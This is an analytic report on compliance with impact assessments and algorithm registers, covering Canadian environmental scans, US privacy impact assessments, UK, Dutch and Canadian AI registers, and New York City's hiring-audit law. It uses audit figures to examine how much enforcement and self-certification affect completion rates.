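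The new template didn't apply to Treasury Board submissions. In those, departments could report their environmental results in an optional appendix, but the appendix for gender-based analysis, which looks at how a policy affects different groups of women and men, was mandatory. The auditors thought that making the environmental appendix optional may have contributed to the patchy use of the directive. That is plausible, but they didn't publish a completion rate for the gender analysis, so it's unclear how much difference the mandatory appendix made.

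The contrast also casts some doubt on the template explanation. The 93% includes Treasury Board submissions, and departments missed only 20 proposals in total. Unless very few of these submissions needed screening, departments must have screened most of them without the template. Few may have needed it, since submissions on matters that Cabinet had already assessed were exempt. The audit doesn't separate the two kinds.

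Internal guidance looks like the weakest explanation for higher screening rates, though it probably helps people who have already decided to screen. National Defence had had a manual since 2012 and still screened only 4 of 122 Cabinet proposals. Western Economic Diversification Canada had had a template for the scan since 2005 and screened none of the 17 proposals it sent to its minister. Public Safety first distributed guidance in the autumn of 2017, yet it screened 15 of 19 Cabinet proposals over that calendar year. Unless most of those proposals came in the last few months, the improvement began before the guidance was distributed.

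A compulsory section in a document that other people read, combined with a real prospect of being audited, probably caused most of the rise in completion. The figures can't separate the two effects. The auditors found no case of anyone refusing a proposal for lack of a scan, so neither was a full gatekeeper. This is somewhat encouraging for people who design voluntary schemes, since it suggests that completion can rise a lot without a formal veto, but it's less encouraging about the value of a completed form.

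### What the 93% leaves out

The biggest omission is proposals sent to individual ministers. In the earlier audits, these made up about three-quarters of all proposals, and departments had screened almost none of them. Departments may have improved here too, but the template gave them no reason to.

The auditors checked that each scan considered environmental effects and reached a documented decision, but they did not judge the quality of the analysis. Of the 244 scans, 228 led to a decision that no detailed assessment was needed, 12 led to a detailed assessment, and 4 left the question open until more was known. The environment department skipped the scans and did detailed assessments for all 19 of its proposals.

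Many Cabinet decisions have little to do with the environment, and the auditors thought the scans contained enough information to support the decision, so the 228 were probably not just token forms. The auditors had been much more critical in 2015, when they found that at least 14 of 34 sampled scans should have led to a detailed assessment and that none had. In 2016 they disagreed with only one of 31 scans, for a National Defence plan to convert a commercial ship to carry fuel, which could spill.

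Better evidence of token work comes from inside one department. Public Safety Canada's *Follow-up Audit on the Implementation of the Commissioner of the Environment* (2019) looked at Cabinet and Treasury Board proposals from April 2018 to June 2019. Some scans were incomplete or unsigned, and the branches that wrote them produced no supporting evidence. A few scans identified possible environmental effects, but no full assessment followed. The analysts the auditors interviewed had no training in the subject and no expert to ask, whereas colleagues doing gender-based analysis had expert support. The follow-up doesn't give the number of bad scans, and one department with a poor history may not be typical. But the findings are roughly what the theory predicts when the only check is whether a form exists.

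In the audits of 2015 to 2017, auditors also checked 108 scans to see whether officials had done them in the first half of a proposal's life, when changing course is still easy. They could confirm this for only 26. For 77, the departments had no record of when the work started.

Nobody outside Cabinet can check whether a scan ever changed a decision. Gelfand told MPs, according to openparliament.ca, that there was "no transparency on the weighting" because Cabinet's deliberations are confidential.

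### The replacement

The directive that replaced the previous one in April 2024 added economic effects to the assessment and tightened the process for Cabinet. Central agencies confirm that an assessment exists, and departments must now record every exemption they use. Cabinet also ordered all departments to use one standard template, according to Environment and Climate Change Canada's *SEEA Process Bulletin 2024-1* (2024).

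The new directive requires assessments for regulations and certain funding requests, but makes them optional for ordinary proposals to individual ministers, where compliance had been worst. This will raise the completion rate even if departments complete no more assessments than before. The change probably sacrificed little, because departments had rarely followed the old rule for these proposals.

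The more promising change is that someone may now read the assessments. Environment and Climate Change Canada can challenge weak analysis and tell a department that it has fallen short. Its *SEEA Process Bulletin 2026-3* (2026) commits it to reviewing any assessment where there are reasonable grounds to think the proposal would change Canada's emissions by at least 0.5 megatonnes in any year, about what 100,000 typical petrol cars emit. It aims to finish each review within five working days.

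Departments still do the first screening themselves, and the bulletin calls for them to share only assessments that note potentially far-reaching effects. A department that wrongly finds no effects may therefore never face a review, unless a central agency or the environment department spots the mistake. Nobody seems to have published a completion rate for the new directive or a count of the proposals that central agencies have sent back.

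## Audits of privacy impact assessments

American agencies report that they have an up-to-date privacy impact assessment (PIA) for more than 80% of the systems that need one, although the law sets no penalty for skipping it. Canadian departments completed a far smaller share of their environmental scans before 2017. The agencies produce the American figures themselves, and there are good reasons to think they are too high. If they are right, though, they count against the prediction that organisations leave assessments undone when nobody checks.

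### What section 208 requires

Section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002 requires agencies to conduct privacy impact assessments (PIAs) for new systems and for changes to existing ones. An agency needs a PIA when it moves paper records onto a computer, makes anonymous information identifiable, or puts an existing system to a new use. The agency's chief information officer or an equivalent official reviews the PIA.

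Section 208 specifies no consequence for an agency that never does a privacy impact assessment (PIA). The White House budget office, OMB, was supposed to put some pressure on agencies, which send it their PIAs with their budget requests. According to the legal scholars Bamberger and Mulligan, in *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008), this check was weak. Responsibility for privacy at OMB had fallen to a policy analyst with little power to challenge an agency, and OMB encouraged agencies to publish their PIAs only after their budgets were final. As of 2008, nobody had challenged a PIA in court.

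### The percentages that agencies report

The annual federal information-security report first included agencies' privacy figures for the 2006 fiscal year (OMB 2007). That year, agencies reported having a complete and current privacy impact assessment (PIA) for 84% of the systems that needed one. In OMB's *FISMA FY 2021 Annual Report to Congress* (2022), the 24 largest agencies had up-to-date PIAs for 3,602 of 4,197 systems (86%), and smaller agencies had them for 641 of 779 (82%). In OMB's *FY23 FISMA Report* (2024), the shares were 81% of 4,913 systems at the largest agencies and 83% of 904 at smaller ones.

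The rate was no higher in 2023 than in 2006, and the agencies themselves reported that roughly 1,100 systems lacked a current PIA. The large agencies' rate fell after 2021 because they added systems faster than they brought PIAs up to date.

Some early figures were plainly wrong. In 2006 the State Department reported PIAs for 151% of its covered systems, and the housing department for 254%. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute this to a difference in terminology, but the figures suggest that nobody checked them carefully.

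The official who reports the figures is also responsible for them. OMB's *FY 2025 SAOP FISMA Metrics* (2025) instructs each agency's senior privacy official to review the agency's own privacy programme and send OMB the results. According to GAO, half of the 24 large agencies had given the senior privacy role to their chief information officer or that officer's deputy. These officials also have to get computer systems built and running.

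Even honest officials would get the completion rate wrong if they didn't know about all their systems. In the 2021 figures, all 24 large agencies said they kept an inventory of systems handling personal information, yet 13 of them told GAO that they didn't always know which systems needed a PIA. Both answers can be true if the inventories are incomplete, which would also inflate the completion rate. If the large agencies had overlooked 1,000 systems in 2023, none of which had a PIA, their true completion rate would have been 67%, not 81%. The real number of overlooked systems is unknown.

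Agencies told GAO how they lose track of systems that need a PIA. A new system normally needs an "authorisation to operate", a formal decision that its security and privacy risks are acceptable, and this requirement often prompts the PIA. Cloud services and old technology put to a new use may never go through that process. In 2021, GAO had found that 13 of 14 agencies didn't know which outside facial recognition systems their own employees were using.

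An agency can also know about a system and fail to notice that its PIA is out of date. The Interior Department ran a personnel and payroll system for other agencies, and a developer's change to it accidentally let some human resources staff see the records of about 147,000 people. According to OMB, the investigation also found that the department hadn't done a PIA after recent changes to the system's architecture. A PIA might not have prevented the breach, but it's hard to see who would have noticed that it was missing if the breach hadn't led to an investigation.

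### GAO's review of 24 agencies

For its 2022 review, GAO compared the written policies of the 24 large agencies with a list of good practices, surveyed their privacy officials and interviewed outside experts. The review can show where the process fails, but unlike the Canadian audits, it can't produce a completion rate to compare with the agencies' own figures.

The main problem was a lack of authority. Thirteen of the 24 agencies said they could not always hold programme staff to account for starting PIAs on time, and one of those said it never could. One agency explained that the privacy offices in its component bodies may lack influence over other offices. Another said programme staff may not see the value of a PIA. These problems probably help explain why so many PIAs start too late to affect a system's design.

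Privacy officials at 22 of the 24 agencies rated PIAs as generally beneficial for managing privacy risks, and two of the outside experts described them as a "speed bump" that can stop an agency from making a bad decision without thinking. This fits the theory that one office gets the benefit of an assessment while another bears the cost and delay.

The privacy officials surveyed have an interest in saying they need more power and staff. Twenty-one agencies said they were short of resources, and most offices would say the same if asked. But officials who said they didn't know about all of their agency's systems seem believable, because they were also admitting a failure.

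The authorisation to operate looks like the most promising place for a gatekeeper, because an official has to approve a system before it runs. The large agencies reported that their senior privacy official reviewed the paperwork beforehand for 59% of the systems they authorised in 2021, and for 88% in 2023. Despite the extra reviews, the share of systems with an up-to-date PIA fell over the same two years. This isn't a fair test of gatekeeping, because the PIA figure covers every system in use, not only those authorised that year, and because the power to review paperwork is weaker than the power to reject it.

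GAO recommended that OMB help agencies share good practice on PIAs, and OMB agreed. About 18 months later, OMB had given no evidence of doing so, according to GAO.

### PIAs for AI systems

Section 208 applies to AI systems that handle personal information, just as it does to other computer systems. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that OMB's guidance doesn't explain how a PIA should deal with the privacy risks of AI, such as a model's ability to identify people by combining supposedly anonymous datasets. Twelve experts convened by GAO said that agencies were also unsure how much they had to involve the public. As a result, agencies may be doing PIAs inconsistently, or using AI systems before dealing with the privacy problems.

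The word "may" is important because this is expert opinion, not a count of AI systems without PIAs. The opinion is consistent with the earlier survey, in which 20 of the 24 agencies said they had trouble applying privacy rules to new technology.

The experts also suggested using AI to draft PIAs, with a human checking the result. Assessments would then take less work, which would probably raise the completion rate. Token assessments would also be easier to produce, and reviewers might find it harder to recognise a fluent draft as empty.

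### Missing PIAs in court

Much of the public evidence about particular missing PIAs comes from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that sues agencies over them. In 2015 it sued for all the unpublished PIAs of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Drug Enforcement Administration. EPIC says it received hundreds of pages from the FBI but no PIA for facial recognition, drones or licence plate readers. In emails from 2012, FBI staff had acknowledged that the licence plate programme needed a PIA and that a draft existed. EPIC (2024) also reports that the immigration enforcement agency ran an electronic monitoring programme, using ankle tags and later a facial recognition app, for nearly 20 years without a dedicated PIA. The agency argued that an older PIA for a different system covered the programme.

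That defence shows how a system can be "covered" in the statistics when nobody has assessed what it does.

EPIC is an advocacy group and picks the worst cases it can find, so its list can't show how common missing PIAs are. An agency's failure to hand over a PIA also doesn't prove that none exists. But the homeland security department's own inspector general, whom EPIC cites, also found that three agencies collected sensitive location data without first doing the PIAs.

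EPIC's lawsuits have had some success: a presidential commission on elections deleted voter data that it had collected without a PIA. But courts have generally held that EPIC lacks standing because it hasn't suffered the kind of harm that would entitle it to sue, so agencies face little risk in court when they skip a PIA.

Congress modelled the privacy impact assessment (PIA) roughly on the environmental impact statement, which many agencies also resisted at first. According to Bamberger and Mulligan, agencies began to take those statements seriously after courts started halting projects that lacked a proper one and a White House council issued increasingly detailed rules. The text of the environmental law did not provide for this oversight. Nothing similar has happened with PIAs, though they have been compulsory for more than 20 years.

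### Two agencies under one law

Some agencies produce good PIAs even though enforcement is weak. To explore why, Bamberger and Mulligan compared two agencies that were considering the same technology, a radio chip that a machine can read from a distance, at about the same time.

The State Department wanted to put a radio chip in American passports that stored the holder's photograph and personal details. The obvious danger was skimming, in which a stranger with a reader picks up the data without the holder noticing. The chip could also let an attacker pick out Americans in a crowd. Officials had discussed skimming internally by January 2003. Yet the department's seven-paragraph privacy impact assessment didn't mention the radio technology or identify any privacy risk, and the department didn't order tests of the passport's vulnerability until months after completing the assessment. The proposed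 rule, published in February 2005, rejected encryption on the grounds that the chip held only what was already printed in the passport.

After public criticism, the department added encryption, a locking code and a cover that blocks skimming. The passport came out a year late. Outsiders had done some of the PIA's job, but by then the department was no longer going to question whether to use a radio chip at all.

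The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wanted to put chips in the forms that foreign visitors carry, to record when they entered and left by land. Each chip would hold only a number linking to a database. The department's two PIAs for the programme, US-VISIT, came to more than 40 pages and set out how data would flow, who would have access, what could go wrong and what the department would do about it. Its privacy officer met privacy and immigration groups, and later PIAs and the final design reflected their concerns. DHS abandoned the chips in 2007 because they were unsuitable for the task. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the PIA process greatly helped to reveal this.

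According to a footnote in the paper, OMB's guidance let agencies decide whether to do a privacy impact assessment when the information concerned foreigners. The thorough assessment was therefore optional, while the seven-paragraph one was required.

Bamberger and Mulligan credit three differences between the departments:

- **An empowered privacy officer.** The law that created DHS also created a privacy officer. The first, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, reported directly to the secretary and largely kept both the secretary and the White House from editing her office's reports. At State, privacy was one of many duties of the assistant secretary for administration, a post that was vacant for more than a year from 2005.
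- **Expert staff.** Kelly hired lawyers and technologists with experience in privacy and placed privacy officers inside the operating units, including one in US-VISIT itself. State relied on civil servants, some of them very experienced, who had much less authority.
- **Outside scrutiny.** Kelly had the department set up a committee of privacy and security experts, mostly from business and universities. It set its own agenda, and officials had to explain their projects to it.

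The dates weaken the third explanation. Both PIAs that Bamberger and Mulligan cite are from 2004, but the department didn't announce the committee's first members until February 2005. The committee therefore can't have improved those two documents, though it may have improved later stages of the programme. Kelly's meetings with campaign groups are a more likely source of the outside influence.

The other two explanations are also hard to separate, because Kelly chose the staff. The comparison may mostly show what one determined official can do with a secretary's backing. After she left, the post was empty for ten months, and her successor was less assertive. By GAO's 2022 survey, 35% of positions in the DHS privacy office were vacant.

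Bamberger and Mulligan list DHS as a whole among the agencies with the poorest PIA coverage in 2006, and GAO found that the department had developed a data-mining tool called ADVISE without assessing its privacy risks, which the law required it to do. A scholar who had compared ADVISE with a good PIA from another agency could have reached the opposite conclusion about the department.

Two cases can't show how much each factor matters, and the analysis is explicitly preliminary. But both departments had the same law and the same weak oversight, so those factors can't explain the difference between the departments. The cases also show that an organisation sometimes does a good assessment that nobody could have forced it to do, as Parks Canada did with its scans. Parks Canada, however, had someone on staff whose job was to care about privacy.

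### Advice and fines

A better test of enforcement would compare places where PIAs are only recommended with places where skipping one can lead to a fine. Britain has had both arrangements. Its data protection regulator published a handbook recommending PIAs in 2007, but most organisations outside central government had no legal duty to do one until the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018.

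The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before an organisation uses personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people, such as monitoring a public place on a large scale. If the assessment finds a high risk that the organisation can't reduce, the organisation must consult the regulator before going ahead, and the regulator can forbid the project. The fine for skipping the assessment can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators do impose these fines, though not always large ones. In 2020 Finland's authority fined a water company €16,000 for tracking its employees' vehicles without an assessment.

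There seems to be no good figure for how many organisations complete privacy impact assessments when they should. They don't have to publish the assessments or routinely send them to the regulator, and each organisation initially decides whether its plans are risky enough to need one. Outsiders therefore can't count the finished assessments or the missing ones. Fines show that some organisations skipped the work, but not what proportion did.

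A large maximum fine doesn't guarantee that organisations will carry out assessments either. If an organisation had a one in 10,000 chance of paying the full €10 million, its expected loss would be €1,000, which is probably less than the cost of a careful assessment. A count of British assessments before and after May 2018 would have shown whether the threat of fines led to more of them, but no reliable count appears to exist.

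## Counts of algorithm registers and algorithmic impact assessments

Governments publish their algorithm registers, so anyone can count the entries, which isn't possible for most European data protection assessments. Britain's register held seven records in March 2024, after more than two years as a voluntary scheme. It held 125 by April 2026, two years after the government told departments to use it. The number of algorithms that should be in the register is much harder to find.

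### United Kingdom

The British government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021 and at first only recommended it, and hardly anyone followed the recommendation. In a survey for the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), 32 of 87 government bodies were using AI in autumn 2023, with 74 uses between them. Eight of the 32 said they were "always or usually compliant" with the standard, according to Computer Weekly, but the register contained only seven records in March 2024. Some of the eight may have had no tools that needed a record.

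Seven records for 74 uses would be a completion rate of 9%, but the true rate could have been higher or lower. The survey counted AI that only helped with internal work, which usually needs no record, and left out simple rule-based tools, some of which may need one.

The government announced in February 2024 that departments had to use the standard as a matter of policy, though no statute requires it. The register had 33 records by January 2025, according to a parliamentary committee's figures in LBC's *Out-of-date government IT systems ‘hampering public sector adoption of AI’*, so departments and other bodies had added fewer than three a month. It then grew by about six a month, to 59 in May 2025 and later to 125, the total given in *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site.

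The announcement evidently wasn't enough by itself. From March 2024, a central team, now part of the Government Digital Service, brought departments in by phases, and each began by mapping its tools. In December 2024, the government published a policy on which bodies and tools the requirement covers, according to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*. The team simplified the template in May 2025, and in July it began offering public bodies sessions on mapping their tools and writing records, according to the service's *Working in the open*. The government also set a public target for departments, but not their associated public bodies, to publish a record by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool they had identified as of March that year.

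The faster pace began soon after the December 2024 policy. The policy may have caused it, since a department can't easily write a record before it knows whether it needs one. But departments that started mapping their tools in 2024 might have finished their first records around then anyway. The help sessions started too late to explain the change, and the pace didn't increase after they began.

The spread of AI probably explains some of the rise, but AI was already spreading during the voluntary period, which produced seven records in 28 months. The central team's work also seems to have encouraged bodies that were under no obligation. In the months before May 2025, the UK government published 26 records from departments and their associated bodies and 10 from devolved administrations and local government, for which the standard is only recommended. One of the 10 came from Camden Council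 in London, which uses an algorithm to find tenants who are falling behind on their rent.

The government met its end-of-2025 target, so the departments' nominal completion rate is 100%, but the departments drew up the list of tools themselves, and tools identified after March 2025 don't count. The Government Digital Service seems to overstate the records' coverage when it says they give it "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. In February 2026, the minister Ian Murray told Parliament that no single compulsory system counts every AI tool in use (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026).

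Murray also said that the government enforces the requirement through spending requests. A team that asks for money for an in-scope tool must commit to publishing a record before it receives the money. This seems stricter than the 2025 guidance, under which a department that answers "no" can still get approval. But the check is at best partial, because the team only has to promise a record, and a tool that needs no new money isn't checked. Murray didn't say how many requests the check had held up. In 2024, the National Audit Office had recommended that the government consider whether it needed further ways to make departments comply.

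### Netherlands

The Dutch register relies on the responsible ministry to encourage public bodies to publish their algorithms, according to a ministerial letter from late 2025 on the website of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate. Most of the pressure comes from motions in parliament.

In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit found that 5% of the 433 AI systems, or about 22, were registered. The 433 included the 167 experiments and 141 systems that organisations had stopped using. If those two groups don't overlap, about 125 systems were in regular use. Even if all 22 registered systems were among them, the registration rate would be only about 18%, so experiments and abandoned systems can't explain most of the gap between 5% and full registration.

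The organisations also said that they hadn't weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of their systems. This may be less alarming than it sounds, because about two-thirds of the systems mainly improved internal processes and had no direct effect on citizens or businesses. But the organisations classified most of their systems as "minimal risk", so they must have given at least some systems that label without weighing the opportunities against the risks.

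The register held 675 entries on 1 January 2025, according to a cabinet letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications. This is compatible with the 5% rate because the register also accepts algorithms that aren't AI, and bodies outside the survey can use it. Parliament was still unhappy with the progress, and in February 2025 it asked every ministry to report on high-risk AI systems and other "impactful" algorithms (Dutch Ministry of Health, Welfare and Sport, 2025). The ministries promised to register the high-risk systems in use by the end of the year. That August the cabinet acknowledged that progress was still insufficient (PONT Data&Privacy, *Room letter with cabinet response to report AI and Algorithm Risks Netherlands*, 2025).

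Some of the ministries' replies include totals against which progress on registration can be measured. The tax administration had 84 impactful algorithms, according to another letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen. It had dealt with 39 of them (46%), grouping some together, which produced 35 published entries. It put no algorithms in the high-risk category. The economic affairs ministry had registered two high-risk systems, ten impactful algorithms and nine others, and was aiming for an up-to-date register by March 2026, according to a document in Officiële Bekendmakingen.

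These bodies made their own lists, so they could have left algorithms off. But once the tax administration has told parliament that it has 84 impactful algorithms, members can ask about the other 45. The Dutch procedure encourages this because, according to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house, an organisation must inventory all its algorithms before deciding which to register.

### Canada

Canada requires a risk assessment for automated government decisions and has a public register of AI systems. A 2019 directive introduced the assessment, called the algorithmic impact assessment. Departments must complete it when they use an automated system to make an administrative decision, or to help an official make one, such as whether a person qualifies for a benefit.

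The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes a questionnaire with 65 questions about a system's risk and 41 about how the department is reducing it. The answers place the system on one of four levels, from little impact to very high impact, and higher levels bring stricter requirements, including on human involvement in decisions. The department fills in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, then publishes the final version.

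The risk questions are worth up to 169 points. A system that scores 90 has 53% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III, or "high impact". If the department also earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, it may take 15% off the system's risk score. The score then drops to 45% of the maximum, which puts the system at Level II.

Not knowing an answer can also lower a department's score, because the instructions say to choose the lowest-scoring option in that case. If the department in this example didn't know the answers to questions that should have added six points, its score would be 84, or just under 50%, and the system would again be at Level II. A team that examines its system less thoroughly can therefore end up with fewer obligations. The instructions also call for a varied team of experts and for documentary evidence on request, which should limit this effect.

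The secretariat oversees compliance, but its guidance doesn't describe any point at which it can block a system that lacks an assessment. The guidance also doesn't give the total number of assessments that departments have published. Anyone can count them on the government's open data portal, but calculating a compliance rate would also require the number of systems that should have been assessed.

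The new register, which the government launched in November 2025, might supply one. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems in it. Many of these, such as tools that transcribe meetings or search legal databases, didn't need an impact assessment because they don't make decisions about members of the public. 44% of the systems were still in development, so their final assessments weren't due yet, and 39%, or about 160, were in production.

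Das and colleagues classed 86% of the systems as internal. If internal systems never needed an assessment, and the other 14% were as likely as the rest to be in production, only about 22 systems would have needed a published assessment. But "internal" refers to who uses the system, and civil servants often use such systems to make decisions about other people. One system highlights details for officers who review applications to hire foreign workers. Another helps border officers flag high-risk travellers, and draws on 28 banks of personal data. The number of systems in the register that needed a published assessment is therefore somewhere between about 22 and 160, too wide a range to give a useful completion rate.

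Canada's government compiled its register from data it already held and asked departments to validate the result, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). The register therefore opened with more than 400 entries, over three times as many as Britain's had collected in more than four years. But the entries only describe what a system does and who built it, and departments don't have to judge its risks. About a quarter of the entries don't specify what data the system uses, and Das and colleagues found that they rarely explain how staff learn to interpret its output or recognise its failures.

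Only 42 of the government's more than 200 departments and agencies appear in the register. Some of the others may use only AI that the register excludes, such as spell checkers and other low-risk features of commercial software.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is the most binding of these rules. Employers who use certain automated tools to screen applicants for jobs or promotions must pay for an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify the people being screened. The fine for a violation can reach $1,500 a day.

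For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). These counts don't support the conclusion that about 95% of employers were breaking the law.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers could buy the same software and only one would be covered. An employer who says a recruiter weighs the score equally with the interview is outside the law, and an outsider can't check this. The study calls the result "null compliance", meaning the public can't tell whether an employer without an audit has broken the law or was never subject to it.

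An audit could also be missing because the employer hadn't heard of the law, was still looking for an auditor, posted the audit somewhere the students didn't find, or disliked the results and kept them private. An 80% compliance rate among covered employers would mean that only about 23 of the 391 used a covered tool. That seems very few given how common hiring software is, but it isn't impossible under such a narrow definition.

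Later evidence also suggests that published audits are rare. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for them for *Auditing the Audits* because the city keeps no central collection. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, but much of it may fall outside the law.

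The audits that employers do publish look suspiciously good. An audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, women have an impact ratio of 0.8, and American regulators treat anything lower as a warning sign of discrimination. Nearly all the ratios in *Null Compliance* were above 0.8. This could be because the tools are fair or because employers publish only good results. When Gerchick and colleagues accounted for applicants whose race or sex was missing from the data, they found that many tools' ratios could fall below 0.8.

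This fits the theory that organisations avoid writing down risks that could hurt them in court. One continuous violation costs an employer at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost much more. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) advises employers to have outside lawyers conduct a "privileged review" of existing audits, which the employer may be able to keep confidential.

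The city did little to find out who was breaking the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the responsible city department's work up to June. The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches, though one company could have had several.

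Timko and Schmidt point out in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies the department checked had already published a bias audit. The department took the companies' names from lists that researchers had compiled. It therefore checked employers who had at least tried to comply, so a company that published nothing was less likely to be checked than one that published a flawed audit.

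The department otherwise relied mainly on complaints. When the state auditors made test complaints about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but it was unlikely to see much if most complaints never reached it. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

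A large fine on paper therefore did little to raise the chance that anyone would notice a missing audit. The theory predicts poor results like these when that chance is low, though nobody can distinguish employers who ignored the law from those it didn't cover.

### New York City's own algorithms

Another city law requires agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they use. They have to report a tool if it uses AI or similar data analysis, helps make decisions, and materially affects the public. Agencies reported 31 tools in 2022, 46 in 2023, 55 in 2024, and 86 in 2025, according to the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). The 86 tools came from 19 of the 58 agencies that took part, and the other 39 reported none.

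It's unclear how much of the increase came from better reporting. Agencies only started using some of the tools in 2025, but six more agencies reported tools than the year before.

The technology office doesn't check whether the lists are complete. Its representative, Alex Foard, told a council hearing in October 2024 that agencies certify their own compliance "and so we accept that certification" (citymeetings.nyc, *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports*, 2024). Council member Jennifer Gutiérrez asked about a tool for spotting defects in buildings' outer walls. State auditors had described it as AI, but the Department of Buildings had reported no tools. Foard said it was up to the department to decide. The department reported no tools for 2025 either.

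The State Comptroller issued a follow-up to a 2023 audit on 27 August 2026. The city had only partly carried out each of the audit's three recommendations, according to Smart Cities Dive. It still had no complete inventory of AI tools, and its risk assessments were on a "consultative or voluntary basis", according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city council has ordered a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to evaluate the tools' risks and take complaints. The office was due by June 2026, and in July City Hall said the budget had funding for six posts.

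### Deciding that a rule doesn't apply

New York State's first inventory of AI use suggests that it can matter a lot when organisations judge for themselves whether a rule covers them. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) reports that only 13 of roughly 100 state agencies disclosed using AI that could directly affect the public. The motor vehicle department listed tools for translating forms and checking documents but left out the facial recognition it had used since 2010. The director of the state's technology office told legislators that the list was probably "smaller than it should be". California reported that none of its agencies had used AI in a high-risk way in the previous year, despite public controversies over several programmes.

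Some of these gaps probably have honest explanations. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists told Zou that agencies could reasonably disagree about whether a tool that ranks permit applications affects the public. The state also let agencies ask to keep tools off the published list for privacy or safety reasons, and didn't say how many had. An outsider can't tell whether an agency that reports nothing has nothing to report, misread a vague rule, or wants to avoid scrutiny. Clearer examples would help agencies that misread the rule, but somebody needs to check the answers of those avoiding scrutiny.

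One easy remedy is to make organisations say so when they have nothing to report. New York City's agencies have to do this for their inventory, which is why Gutiérrez could ask about the Department of Buildings by name. Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to file anything if they decide it doesn't cover them. Such a statement is useful only if somebody follows it up, and nearly two years after the hearing the city still had no complete inventory.

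The table compares the six instruments. The range for Canada's impact assessment is an estimate based on its AI register.

| Instrument | Binding force | Count | Best available denominator | What moved the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK algorithm register | Policy requirement for departments; spending check | 125 records (April 2026) | 74 AI uses in autumn 2023 | Requirement, clearer scope, central team |
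| Dutch Algorithm Register | Encouragement; ministries' promises to parliament | 675 entries (January 2025) | 433 AI systems in 2024, 5% of them registered | Probably pressure from parliament |
| Canadian impact assessment | Policy requirement since 2019 | No total in the official guidance | Roughly 22 to 160 systems in production | Unknown |
| Canadian AI register | Central government project | 409 systems (November 2025) | Unknown; 42 of over 200 bodies appear | Government compiled existing data |
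| NYC Local Law 144 | Law with fines, weakly enforced | 18 audit reports among 391 employers | Unknown; employers decide whether they are covered | No clear rise to explain |
| NYC algorithm inventory | Law; agencies certify themselves | 86 tools (2025) | Unknown; 19 of 58 agencies reported tools | New tools and more agencies reporting |

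## Statistical studies and experiments on voluntary programmes

In the 1990s, members of the main American chemical trade association had to assess their own environmental progress every year and submit the results with the chief executive's signature. Their pollution fell no faster than that of chemical companies outside the association. Researchers can make this comparison because large American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government whether or not they join a voluntary programme. Algorithm registers don't give outsiders comparable data on organisations that stay out of them.

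The emissions data show whether firms that promised to assess themselves and improve went on to pollute less. That is arguably more important than how many self-assessments the firms completed or how good they were, which the data don't show.

### Why joiners are a misleading sample

Suppose half of an industry's 100 firms are careful and cut their pollution by 10% a year, while the other half are careless and cut theirs by 2%. A voluntary programme attracts 40 careful firms and 10 careless ones, and has no effect on any of them. Its members still cut their pollution by 8.4% a year on average, compared with 3.6% for the other firms. An honest official could conclude from these figures that the programme more than doubles the rate at which firms cut pollution.

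This is selection bias. It can also make a useful programme look ineffective, if careless firms join to improve their image.

Researchers can reduce the bias by comparing members with non-members of similar size in the same line of business. They can also compare each firm with its own past, which removes the effect of differences between firms that stay constant over time. A more ambitious method uses an instrument, meaning something that makes a firm more likely to join but doesn't affect its pollution in any other way. All of these methods rely on assumptions that are hard to check. Experiments are more reliable because the researcher assigns treatments at random, but this is hard to do for a programme that firms are free to ignore.

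### Responsible Care without sanctions

The chemical association created its programme, Responsible Care, after the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The association required its members to take part. The programme's codes listed over 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies had to keep reducing waste, but they could meet this requirement by using less paper in their offices.

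The association required members to complete a self-assessment every year but did not enforce this. One board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Although its policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, it had never expelled anyone for this.

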